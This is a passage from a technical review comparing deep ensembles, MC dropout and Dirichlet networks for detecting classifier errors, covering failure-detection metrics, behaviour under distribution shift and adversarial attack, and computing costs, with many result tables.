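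The deep ensemble and MC dropout beat the baseline on both measures, but the differences were small. The average accuracy among accepted predictions differed by no more than 0.03 across nearly all methods. A small loss of accuracy can also cancel a gain in ranking of the size most methods showed. For example, if the baseline had a failure AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 78.5%, a method with an AUROC 0.014 higher but an accuracy of 77.7% would leave just as many silent failures.

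The comparison also gave the more elaborate methods an advantage. Mucsányi and colleagues computed up to fourteen confidence scores for each method that produces a distribution of predictions, and reported the best one. The baseline makes a single prediction, so it cannot use scores based on disagreement between predictions. Most methods still finished so close to the baseline despite this advantage, which makes the result more convincing.

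With a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, most methods had a failure AUROC within 0.02 of the baseline's, and the best reached 0.95. Average accuracy among accepted predictions was above 99% for every method except one designed for out-of-distribution detection. So few errors remain that this accuracy hardly distinguishes good methods on CIFAR-10.

### Silent failures at a chosen threshold

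A classifier in a clinic or a car uses one threshold, and Henne and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS chose two measures that describe the threshold's effect directly. The remaining error rate is the number of wrong predictions above the threshold divided by the number of all inputs, and the remaining accuracy rate is the same fraction for correct predictions. The two rates add up to coverage. Averaging the remaining error rate over all levels of coverage gives AUGRC.

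On CIFAR-10, a threshold could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, with a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. For 10,000 images, the threshold would accept 7,500 correct predictions and about 200 wrong ones, an error rate of 2.6% among accepted predictions. A person would have to check the other 2,300 images, of which the classifier had already labelled roughly 1,300 correctly.

Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off between the two rates on all three datasets. Henne and colleagues used seven members and 100 dropout passes to show each method at its best, although five members and 10 to 20 passes were nearly as good. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ensemble's threshold could cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of correct predictions. MC dropout could lower it further, but only by losing almost four percentage points of remaining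 accuracy. These reductions amount to at most a few dozen images.

The evidential network did almost as well as MC dropout on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it performed so poorly with both architectures that Henne and colleagues left it out. This fits the accuracy problems that evidential networks can have with many classes.

Softmax did surprisingly well on the traffic signs, close to MC dropout. Its curve stopped earlier, however, so it could not reduce the remaining error rate as far as the other methods at any tested threshold. The choice of thresholds may partly explain this. Henne and colleagues tested thresholds in steps of 0.005, up to 0.995. Softmax often gives probabilities above 0.995, and the tested thresholds cannot separate these predictions, even if their order is informative. A user could avoid this problem by setting the threshold by rank, for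 example by referring the least confident 30% of images.

### Errors measured against fifty human labels

A test label can hide the fact that people disagree about an image. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, to separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. They define the risk of a prediction as the share of people who chose a different class. Regret is the part of that risk that a perfect classifier would avoid:

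regret = share of people who chose the most common class − share who chose the predicted class

For example, suppose 45 of 50 people label an image "cat" and the other five label it "dog". If the network predicts "cat", the risk is 0.1 and the regret is zero, because no other answer would have been better. If it predicts "dog", the risk is 0.9 and the regret is 0.8.

Regret is therefore zero unless the network disagrees with the most common human label. It closely matches ordinary error, except that errors on ambiguous images count less. To grade a confidence score, Paplhám and colleagues average the regret among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage. They then rescale the result so that the best possible ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

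The next table gives this rescaled regret with each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the confidence score, and then with its estimate of total uncertainty. For an ensemble or MC dropout, the total uncertainty score ranks inputs by their highest averaged probability. The sampling-based methods used 20 samples, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Rescaled regret, epistemic score | Rescaled regret, total score |
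|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 93.4% | 0.726 | 0.115 |
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| Posterior network | 93.5% | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| Natural posterior network | 94.7% | 2.862 | 0.153 |

The deep ensemble has the highest accuracy of the fourteen methods, and with the total score it also ranks first at detecting errors. With the epistemic score, it drops to sixth and the evidential network comes second. The choice of score makes an even larger difference for MC dropout, which is excellent with one and little better than random with the other.

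This happens because, for this type of regret, the estimated epistemic score is zero whenever every member or dropout pass chooses the same class, even if each gives that class a probability of only 0.4. Most inputs then tie at zero, and the evaluation accepts tied inputs in random order. The highest averaged probability still differs between these inputs, so it can rank them.

The choice of uncertainty estimate matters less when the estimates come from entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues found that expected entropy and mutual information ranked ImageNet images very similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that provide both. In Paplhám and colleagues' results, the ensemble's entropy-based scores also performed similarly, with a rescaled regret of 0.478 for the epistemic score and 0.450 for the total score.

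These last two numbers use a different kind of regret, based on log loss, which penalises probabilities that differ from the human ones even when the predicted class is right. If 90% of people say "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its log-loss regret is 0.29 nats even though "cat" is the best answer. A score can therefore do well on this measure by finding underconfident predictions rather than wrong ones.

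Rescaling can also hide a large difference in performance. On log-loss regret, the evidential network had the best rescaled result of the fourteen methods, at 0.153. Before rescaling, it had the worst, at 0.814 nats, compared with 0.136 for the deep ensemble. The evidential score ranked the network's regrets very well, but those regrets were much larger than the ensemble's.

The study has no plain softmax network for comparison. The nearest substitute is MC dropout at a rate of 0.1, which Paplhám and colleagues added to the last layer of a trained network. The ensemble was one percentage point more accurate than this substitute and ranked its own errors somewhat better. This result is more favourable to ensembles than the one Bernhardt and colleagues found.

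### AUGRC reverses the order

Paplhám and colleagues also report regret for the epistemic score divided by the total number of inputs, as in AUGRC. If every error counted equally, this measure, once rescaled, would equal 2 × (1 − failure AUROC). This formula gives an approximate failure AUROC for each method, which can be combined with the method's accuracy to approximate its AUGRC.

| Method, ranked by epistemic score | Accuracy | Approximate failure AUROC | Approximate AUGRC | Silent failures per 10,000 inputs |
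|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.92 | 0.0118 | 118 |
| Posterior network | 93.5% | 0.90 | 0.0085 | 85 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.82 | 0.0081 | 81 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 93.4% | 0.64 | 0.0246 | 246 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.55 | 0.0232 | 232 |

The evidential network has the highest failure AUROC, but it leaves about 45% more silent failures than the ensemble. The ensemble and the posterior network are too close for this kind of approximation to separate. MC dropout comes last on both measures because of the ties, so its results here are weak evidence of how it would do with a better score.

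Using the highest averaged probability would further improve the ensemble's position. With networks like these, no better confidence score could make up for the evidential network's lower accuracy. Even with a perfect ranking, its 970 errors per 10,000 inputs would leave 47 silent failures, averaged over all levels of coverage. An ensemble with an accuracy of 95.9% matches that figure with a failure AUROC of only 0.902. That is not hard to reach, since Jaeger and colleagues measured about 0.94 on CIFAR-10 for both MC dropout and ConfidNet.

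### Findings that depend on the dataset, the training or the score

The ensemble has an advantage in accuracy in all four studies, across different architectures and with three to seven members. MC dropout fairly consistently has a weak effect when the score is the averaged probability. The methods' ranking on failure AUROC varies much more between studies.

The ranking of methods changes between datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet of 0.50 for failure AUROC and 0.26 for accuracy. When they scored each method's confidence as a forecast of whether its prediction was correct, the deep ensemble came first on CIFAR-10 and the evidential network came first on ImageNet. A user choosing a method for a large image classifier should therefore give little weight to its rank on CIFAR-10.

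The architecture can matter as much. Henne and colleagues also tried VGG16, a deeper network, and found that its predictions hardly differed between dropout passes on any of the three datasets, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspect that a large network learns many redundant paths to the same answer on such easy images. MC dropout adds almost nothing to the softmax baseline when the passes don't differ.

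The type of training label can change which method does best. Paplhám and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on eight smaller datasets that cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy and have several human labels per image. They trained each method twice, once with only the most common label for each image and once with the full distribution of human labels. The table shows the rescaled regret with the epistemic score, averaged over the eight datasets.

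| Method | Trained on the most common label | Trained on the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.290 | 0.513 |
| Posterior network | 0.369 | 0.292 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.406 | 0.462 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.678 |

The evidential network drops from first to third, and the posterior network moves into first. The table is more reliable for these two Dirichlet networks than for ensembles and MC dropout, because this score gives the latter many ties. The two networks changed order even though both columns used the same images and architecture, which is a reason not to rely on any single comparison.

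## Which method still finds errors when the data change?

None of the three methods reliably finds errors when the data change. Deep ensembles have the best record of staying accurate and calibrated, but the main studies supporting them do not measure how well they rank their errors. MC dropout helps some networks and badly harms others. Dirichlet networks often recognise unusual inputs, but small deliberate changes to an image can mislead them.

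### Four kinds of change

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct class as it was from changes that introduce new classes.

| Change | Example | Can the classifier still be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A photograph with added noise, blur or fog | Yes |
| New subtype | A breed of ape absent from the training images | Yes |
| New source | Tissue slides from another hospital, or photographs from another wildlife camera | Yes |
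| New class | A house number given to a classifier of animals | No |

In the first three cases, a good detector of unusual inputs can be a poor detector of errors. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 clear photographs and 30 errors on 100 foggy ones. A perfect fog detector would refer all the foggy photographs, including the 70 the classifier got right, and miss the 10 errors on clear ones. Its failure AUROC would be only 0.66 over all 200 photographs, and 0.5 over the foggy photographs alone, because they would all get the same score.

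Jaeger and colleagues tested a score of this type, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. When some digits were missing from the SVHN training set, the distance score separated correct predictions from unknown digits with a failure AUROC of 97.3%, against 93.8% for the maximum softmax probability. When the test images were new subtypes of the broad classes in CIFAR-100, the distance score's AUROC was only 57.6%, against 81.8% for softmax. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also gave very uneven results for robots in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which fits the observation that a robot can succeed in a situation unlike its training data.

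### The case for ensembles

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that ensembles cope well with shifted data. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on corrupted copies, using 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Their ensembles had ten members, and MC dropout averaged 128 passes. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets, and lower is better for both measures.

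| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier score | CIFAR-10 calibration error | ImageNet Brier score | ImageNet calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

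The ensemble's Brier score was 30% lower than the single network's on CIFAR-10 and 9% lower on ImageNet. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift. MC dropout came second on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it more than halved the calibration error but had a worse Brier score than the single network, probably because its probabilities were less informative about which class was correct.

Temperature scaling, fitted on images like the training data, worked well on mildly corrupted images but much less well on severely corrupted ones. A temperature that corrects overconfidence at one error rate will be too low once the error rate has doubled.

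These results do not settle which method finds errors best, because the Brier score does not measure ranking alone and the study does not report failure AUROC. Ovadia and colleagues plotted accuracy above each confidence threshold for blurred images, and ensembles and MC dropout were more accurate than the single network at high thresholds. But fewer of a less confident network's predictions pass a threshold of 0.9, so higher accuracy above it need not mean better ranking. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they also rely on calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

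Ensembles did not do best in every test. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in advertising-click data by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. Once that share passed 60%, MC dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles. The researchers also mixed bacterial DNA sequences from ten known classes with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best there, but even their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

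### MC dropout helps one network and harms another

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, measures error detection directly under all four kinds of change. It includes MC dropout but neither deep ensembles nor Dirichlet networks. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for the softmax baseline and for MC dropout, whose score is the highest class probability after averaging over 50 passes. CAMELYON contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

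| Test data | Convolutional network, softmax | Convolutional network, MC dropout | Vision transformer, softmax | Vision transformer, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 69.0 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| CAMELYON, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |
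| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with house numbers | 533 | 546 | 456 | 490 |

MC dropout helped the convolutional network on familiar data and usually helped it a little on shifted data. It helped the vision transformer slightly on familiar CIFAR-100 and CAMELYON images, but did much worse on corrupted images and on images from new hospitals and cameras. A user who compared the two methods only on familiar slides would have chosen MC dropout and got nearly five times the AURC at a new hospital.

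AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so the table doesn't show which got worse. Jaeger and colleagues report the two separately. The next table combines them into an approximate AUGRC, with the softmax result first in each cell.

| Network and test data | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Approximate AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 47.4% → 48.8% | 80.8% → 82.1% | 0.186 → 0.176 |
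| Transformer, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 77.0% → 72.6% | 87.3% → 86.8% | 0.049 → 0.064 |
| Transformer, new cameras | 74.0% → 59.7% | 89.0% → 87.4% | 0.055 → 0.112 |
| Transformer, new hospitals | 83.4% → 60.5% | 78.6% → 64.4% | 0.043 → 0.163 |

On corrupted images and new cameras, the transformer with MC dropout ranked its errors almost as well as the baseline did, but it made more of them. If failure AUROC had stayed at the baseline's level, the fall in accuracy alone would have produced about 93% of the increase in AUGRC in both cases. At the new hospitals, the fall in accuracy would have produced about 72% of the increase, and the ranking of errors also became much worse.

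Test-time dropout may not have caused the collapse at the new hospitals. Jaeger and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its AURC on familiar validation images. For CAMELYON, this made the MC dropout network's learning rate three times the baseline's. The baseline was also trained without dropout. Both networks classified 99.6% of the slides from familiar hospitals correctly, so the validation images could hardly have shown that one of them would fail elsewhere. The learning rates for iWildCam differed in the same way. On CIFAR-100 they were equal, which makes dropout a more likely explanation for the loss under corruption.

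The benchmark results also give reason to doubt that mutual information is a good signal for unknown classes. When Jaeger and colleagues mixed house numbers into the CIFAR-10 test set, the convolutional network's failure AUROC was 90.4% with mutual information and 96.2% with expected entropy. They had expected mutual information to do well in this setting.

Even when a method's scores still rank errors well, a threshold set on the old data may let too many errors through. Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet's scores on familiar CIFAR-100 images to find a threshold that should keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The threshold worked on new images from the same source but began to fail as the images became more corrupted. A clinic that moves a classifier to a new scanner would therefore need labelled cases from that scanner to check its threshold.

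### Dirichlet networks under shift and attack

Much of the evidence on Dirichlet networks concerns how well they detect shifted data, and it is inconsistent. *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that recognise people's activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. An evidential network separated shifted recordings from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.897 over eleven kinds of shift, compared with 0.662 for softmax. Moving the receiver raised the network's uncertainty even when the person, room and activities stayed the same. If the receiver's position does not affect the classifier's answers, this higher uncertainty gives false warnings of error.

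*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares how well several methods separate corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The original evidential network did worse than softmax.

| Method | Mildest corruption | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.4% | 75.0% |
| Original evidential network | 54.8% | 70.2% |
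| Flexible evidential network, a newer variant | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| The paper's own method | 58.8% | 79.7% |

The newer variants beat softmax by a few points. Mild corruption is hard for every method to recognise.

Deliberate attacks are a harsher test, because the attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four Dirichlet networks: an evidential network, a prior network, a posterior network and one distilled from an ensemble. The radius of an attack is the Euclidean length of the change to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of radius 0.5 changes a typical value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than 0.01.

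The first attacks were designed only to change the predicted class. Kopetzki and colleagues then used differential entropy to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, and to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The table gives the areas under the precision-recall curve for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Correct or wrong, no attack | Correct or wrong, radius 0.5 | Attacked or clean, radius 0.5 | Attacked or clean, radius 4 |
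|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 97.9% | 10.2% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
| Prior | 92.9% | 37.6% | 55.6% | 35.4% |
| Posterior | 98.7% | 7.8% | 42.1% | 31.2% |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 97.6% | 18.1% | 57.3% | 31.4% |

The large drop between the first two columns is little evidence about ranking. The values behave like the area under a curve for correct predictions, and that area approaches zero when an attack makes nearly every prediction wrong.

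The last two columns show a more serious problem. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random score gives an area of about 50%, and the worst possible ranking about 31%. At the largest radius, the posterior and distilled networks were therefore more certain about almost every attacked image than about the clean ones. A user who referred the most uncertain images would have referred the clean ones first.

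Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the networks' uncertainty estimates by altering images. When they altered the CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, the evidential network's area under the curve for separating them from SVHN house numbers fell from 80.3% to 21.7%. Training on attacked images made the class predictions more robust but did not help any of the networks detect attacks. Depending on the training, each network became harder to mislead about either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not both.

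The study rules out vacuity and similar scores as a defence against someone who wants to fool the classifier. It does not show that Dirichlet networks are more fragile than the alternatives, because it did not attack MC dropout, ensembles or a softmax network. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a method can raise accuracy under attack and still be poor at rejecting errors, so a test has to measure both accuracy and error rejection.

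### Certainty far from the data

All three methods can give confident predictions for inputs far from anything in the training set. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) showed this in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, using synthetic data with known class probabilities. Each input was a point on a plane. The two classes overlapped, and most points lay within a distance of about 30 from the centre. The researchers trained an ensemble, an evidential network, an MC dropout network and two Bayesian models that do not use neural networks on 250 to 10,000 points.

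Near the training data, every method was reasonably well calibrated. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, the neural networks usually gave one class a probability close to 1, with uncertainty close to zero. On one dataset, the evidential network's results were noisier at 80 to 120, with probabilities around 0.9. A Gaussian process, one of the two Bayesian models, instead gave each class a probability of about 0.5, with high uncertainty.

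The likely cause is the ReLU activation. Far enough from the data, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, so the gap between its logits keeps growing with distance. If the gap is 0.1 times the distance for one ensemble member and 0.2 times for another, their probabilities at a distance of 20 are 0.88 and 0.98. At 100, both exceed 0.9999 and the difference between them is negligible. Averaging helps only if the members' gaps grow in opposite directions, which rarely happened. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which is bounded, raised the uncertainty only sometimes.

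This kind of certainty is sometimes justified. In the outer region of one dataset, the networks' confident probabilities almost matched the true ones, while the Gaussian process was underconfident. In another test, the two classes had identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. With a weak enough penalty, the evidential network gave 0.5 far from the data, but its estimated uncertainty about that probability was still near zero.

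Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three simple datasets. Photographs have thousands of dimensions and bounded pixel values, so unlike points on a plane, they cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The study is best read as proof that none of these methods guarantees higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

### A test at another hospital

A method that is good at recognising images unlike its training data can be poor at finding errors. In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate cardiovascular risk from carotid ultrasound images. They tested them on held-out images from the same collection, 87 images from Attikon University Hospital in Greece and 780 breast ultrasound images. All the figures below are AUROCs.

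| Task | MC dropout | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on the familiar collection | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Finding errors at the new hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Telling the new hospital's images from familiar ones | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Telling breast images from familiar ones | 0.959 | 0.764 |

MC dropout was far better than the ensemble at recognising breast images but far worse at finding errors on familiar images. At the new hospital, both methods detected that the images came from elsewhere, but neither reliably identified which predictions were wrong. Their AUROCs for finding errors there were near 0.5, with a standard error of at least 0.06 because there were only 87 images, so neither differs clearly from chance.

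Besides using different equipment, the new hospital had a larger share of high-risk images, about 77% compared with 27% in the training collection. The labels also had different definitions. In the training collection, "high risk" meant a cardiovascular event at the start of the study or within three years. At the hospital, it meant symptoms or an artery narrowed by more than 70%. A network's prediction can therefore be sound by the first definition but wrong by the second, and no measure of the network's own uncertainty could reveal such an error.

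MC dropout used one frozen pretrained network with new dropout layers on top, while the ensemble combined three different architectures, all fine-tuned on the ultrasound images. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the method, and the ensemble's advantage on familiar errors may come from the fine-tuning.

### Pretrained vision models

Large-scale pretraining raises accuracy under many shifts, as the transformer's results in FD-Shifts show, but it does not remove confident errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained image encoders on satellite photographs with added cloud. At the third level of cloud, the average calibration error was 0.400 for encoders pretrained on satellite data and 0.241 for general-purpose encoders. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it, giving 0.403 and 0.251. Ensembles removed only part of the calibration error, and rejecting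 the least confident predictions did not catch errors made at high confidence. The encoders were kept frozen, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

How strongly uncertainty responds to a shift in the data also depends on the network's architecture. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compared MC dropout with a variant that skips whole blocks of layers, using networks that locate objects in photographs. On pictures of tattoos, the accuracy of the detector Faster R-CNN fell by about 76% and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. Another detector, RT-DETR, lost 69% of its accuracy, but its entropy barely changed. The choice of detector mattered much more than the choice of sampling method, since the two methods performed about equally.

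One promising approach keeps the softmax score and adds information that it lacks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* observes that most measures based on a network's internal features repeat what the softmax probability already contains, which is how well the classes separate. Its own signal measures whether the part of the features that ordinary training images hardly use is typical of the predicted class. The researchers chose all settings on familiar data and tested five pretrained networks in 385 comparisons under shift. Adding the signal matched or improved on the softmax baseline in 382 of them, measured by AURC minus the lowest value possible at the classifier's accuracy. The largest gains came on natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects and objects photographed from unusual angles.

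## What does each method cost, and would a larger single network do as well?

A deep ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computing as one network, both to train and to run. MC dropout adds little computing to training but multiplies the computing needed for each prediction. A Dirichlet network needs about as much computing as an ordinary one, once its user has found settings that work. A larger single network can match a small ensemble's accuracy and calibration, but not always with the same amount of computing.

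In the table, M is the number of ensemble members and T is the number of dropout passes.

| Cost | Softmax network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Dirichlet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 1 | M | About 1 |
| Stored weights | 1× | 1× | M× | About 1×, plus any density model |
| Forward passes per input | 1 | T | M | 1 |
| Response time, one pass after another | 1× | T× | M× | About 1× |
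| Architecture | Unchanged | Needs dropout layers | Unchanged | Outputs Dirichlet parameters |
| Extra tuning | None | Dropout rate | None | Loss, activation and penalty weight |
| Extra data | None | None | None | Out-of-distribution examples for prior networks |

Tuning can cancel out the savings from training one network instead of several. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists as an advantage of ensembles that they need no special loss and no more tuning than a single network. Trying five penalty weights, with one training run for each, means training as many networks as a five-member ensemble does.

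### A worked example

Suppose a network takes 48 hours to train on one graphics processor (GPU) and 20 milliseconds to run one forward pass. The 48 hours is the average that Abe, Buchanan and colleagues estimated for their ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). The table compares five ensemble members with ten dropout passes.

| Method | GPU-hours to train | Response time, one pass after another | Response time, all passes at once | GPU-hours per million inputs |
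|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 48 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 5.6 |
| MC dropout | 48 | 200 ms | 20 ms | 55.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 240 | 100 ms | 20 ms | 27.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 48 for each setting tried | 20 ms | 20 ms | 5.6 |

MC dropout takes 192 fewer GPU-hours to train than the ensemble, but each prediction takes 100 milliseconds more GPU time. Beyond about 6.9 million inputs, the ensemble uses less GPU time in total. At four images per woman, the German screening study described earlier would have produced fewer than two million inputs, so MC dropout would still have used less.

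Restricting dropout to the last layers reduces this time. If the layers after the first dropout layer account for 5% of the computation, ten passes take 29 milliseconds instead of 200.

### What running in parallel saves

Ensemble members train independently, so five GPUs can train all five in 48 hours. The same GPUs can process an input in about 20 milliseconds, plus the time to combine the results. Total GPU time is still 240 hours for training and 100 milliseconds per input. The ensemble also needs memory for all five sets of weights, whereas dropout passes share one set.

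A single GPU may be enough if processing one input leaves most of it idle. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with measurements on a small network that predicts molecular properties.

| Method | One molecule at a time | In batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, one pass | 2.3 ms per molecule | 0.04 ms per molecule |
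| MC dropout, 50 passes | 115 ms per molecule | 1.9 ms per molecule |

The evidential network took about 2.6 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 molecules, hardly longer than for one. The same GPU could therefore probably process 50 copies of one molecule, each with a different dropout mask, in about the time of a single pass. Full batches leave no idle capacity, and with them MC dropout took about 48 times as long per molecule as the evidential network. Running the passes in parallel therefore helps a clinic that analyses one scan at a time more than a service that keeps its GPU busy. It also helps less with a large network, because a single input may already occupy the whole GPU.

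netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), the final report of a project on object detection for small devices, gives speeds for a compact detector called YOLO11n. Its "ensemble" copies only parts of the network, so it is cheaper than a full deep ensemble.

| Method | Images per second, A100 GPU | Images per second, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | About 750 | 21 |
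| Evidential network | Slightly below 750 | 19 |
| Partial ensemble | Below 600 | 16 |
| MC dropout | About 200 | Below 7 |

On the ordinary processor, the time per image rose from 48 milliseconds for the plain detector to more than 140 for MC dropout. The networks were trained mostly on clear-weather traffic scenes and tested on other driving datasets, some with fog or rain. All four found objects about equally well, and the plain detector's own confidence was best on every measure of uncertainty, including AUROC for separating correct detections from incorrect ones. These results come from one small detector and give little evidence about what a full ensemble would have added.

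### Ensembles against evidential networks on molecules

Gruich and colleagues also measured how using five times the computing affects accuracy. Their task was regression, which means predicting a number instead of a class. The evidential network therefore output the parameters of a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution instead of a Dirichlet. The ensembles had five members of the same basic design, trained with squared error.

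The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in units of the training data's standard deviation, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The last two columns show how many of the true values fell inside intervals that should contain 90% of them.

| Dataset | Training molecules | Error, ensemble | Error, evidential | Inside interval, ensemble | Inside interval, evidential |
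|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity (pKa) | 6,996 | 0.692 | 0.588 | 84% | 41% |
| Solar cell efficiency (HOPV) | 272 | 1.437 | 0.849 | 34% | 79% |
| BACE enzyme inhibition | 1,210 | 0.515 | 0.549 | 48% | 73% |
| CDK2 enzyme inhibition | 1,648 | 0.520 | 0.634 | 59% | 53% |
| hERG heart channel inhibition | 6,690 | 0.447 | 0.628 | 54% | 52% |
| Water solubility (ESOL) | 902 | 0.429 | 0.512 | 36% | 81% |
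| Lipophilicity | 3,360 | 0.399 | 0.526 | 66% | 67% |
| Hydration energy (FreeSolv) | 513 | 0.711 | 0.625 | 66% | 73% |

The ensemble had the lower error on five of the eight datasets, by 6% to 29%. The evidential network's intervals were closer to the 90% target on five datasets, although both methods were usually overconfident. Ensemble members trained with squared error predict a value but not its noise, so intervals based only on their disagreement would tend to be too narrow.

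On the solar cell data, the ensemble did worse than always predicting the average target value. Averaging the members' predictions never gives a higher squared error than the members have on average, so the members must have trained badly. On the acidity data, one of the five repeats had an error of 1.21, while the other four ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Gruich and colleagues conclude that ensembles are unreliable on small datasets, but their study has no single network trained with squared error, so it can't separate the effect of ensembling from that of the loss. It also measured only calibration, and didn't test whether the uncertainty ranked the predictions by their error.

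### A larger network in place of an ensemble

Before their experiments on forcing ensemble members to differ, Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles offer anything that a better single network does not. They used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks, covering 32 architectures, and 78 existing ImageNet networks. They also trained five copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures, and combined the copies into ensembles.

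The most direct comparison is between an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of images from the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of equal performance. A second pairing, with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, gave similar results.

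The next test measured robustness to shifted data. When single networks' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points fall close to a line. A method is "effectively robust" if it lies above this line, meaning it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data predicts. Ensembles lay on nearly the same line as single networks, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. The results were similar for likelihood, Brier score and a measure of calibration. Mixed-architecture ensembles, MC dropout and BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble described below that needs fewer computing resources, showed no effective robustness either.

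Abe and colleagues used the variance split described earlier to separate the members' disagreement from their average individual uncertainty. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as expected, but it rose along with the members' individual uncertainty. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted data. In a simple simulation, by contrast, a Gaussian process had more epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even at the same noise level.

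These findings are evidence against the idea that an ensemble has a special ability to recognise changed data. They are weaker evidence about failure detection, because none of the tests measured how well confidence ranked errors below correct predictions. The last test also compares averages over groups of images, so disagreement within a group could still be higher for the images the ensemble gets wrong.

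Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training a single network to perform as well isn't always easy. A user with a working classifier can add members by repeating the same training, whereas a larger network may need a new design and new tuning. Their results show that a single network can replace an ensemble, but they don't establish that it needs less computing, because the two were matched by performance.

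### Comparisons at equal computing

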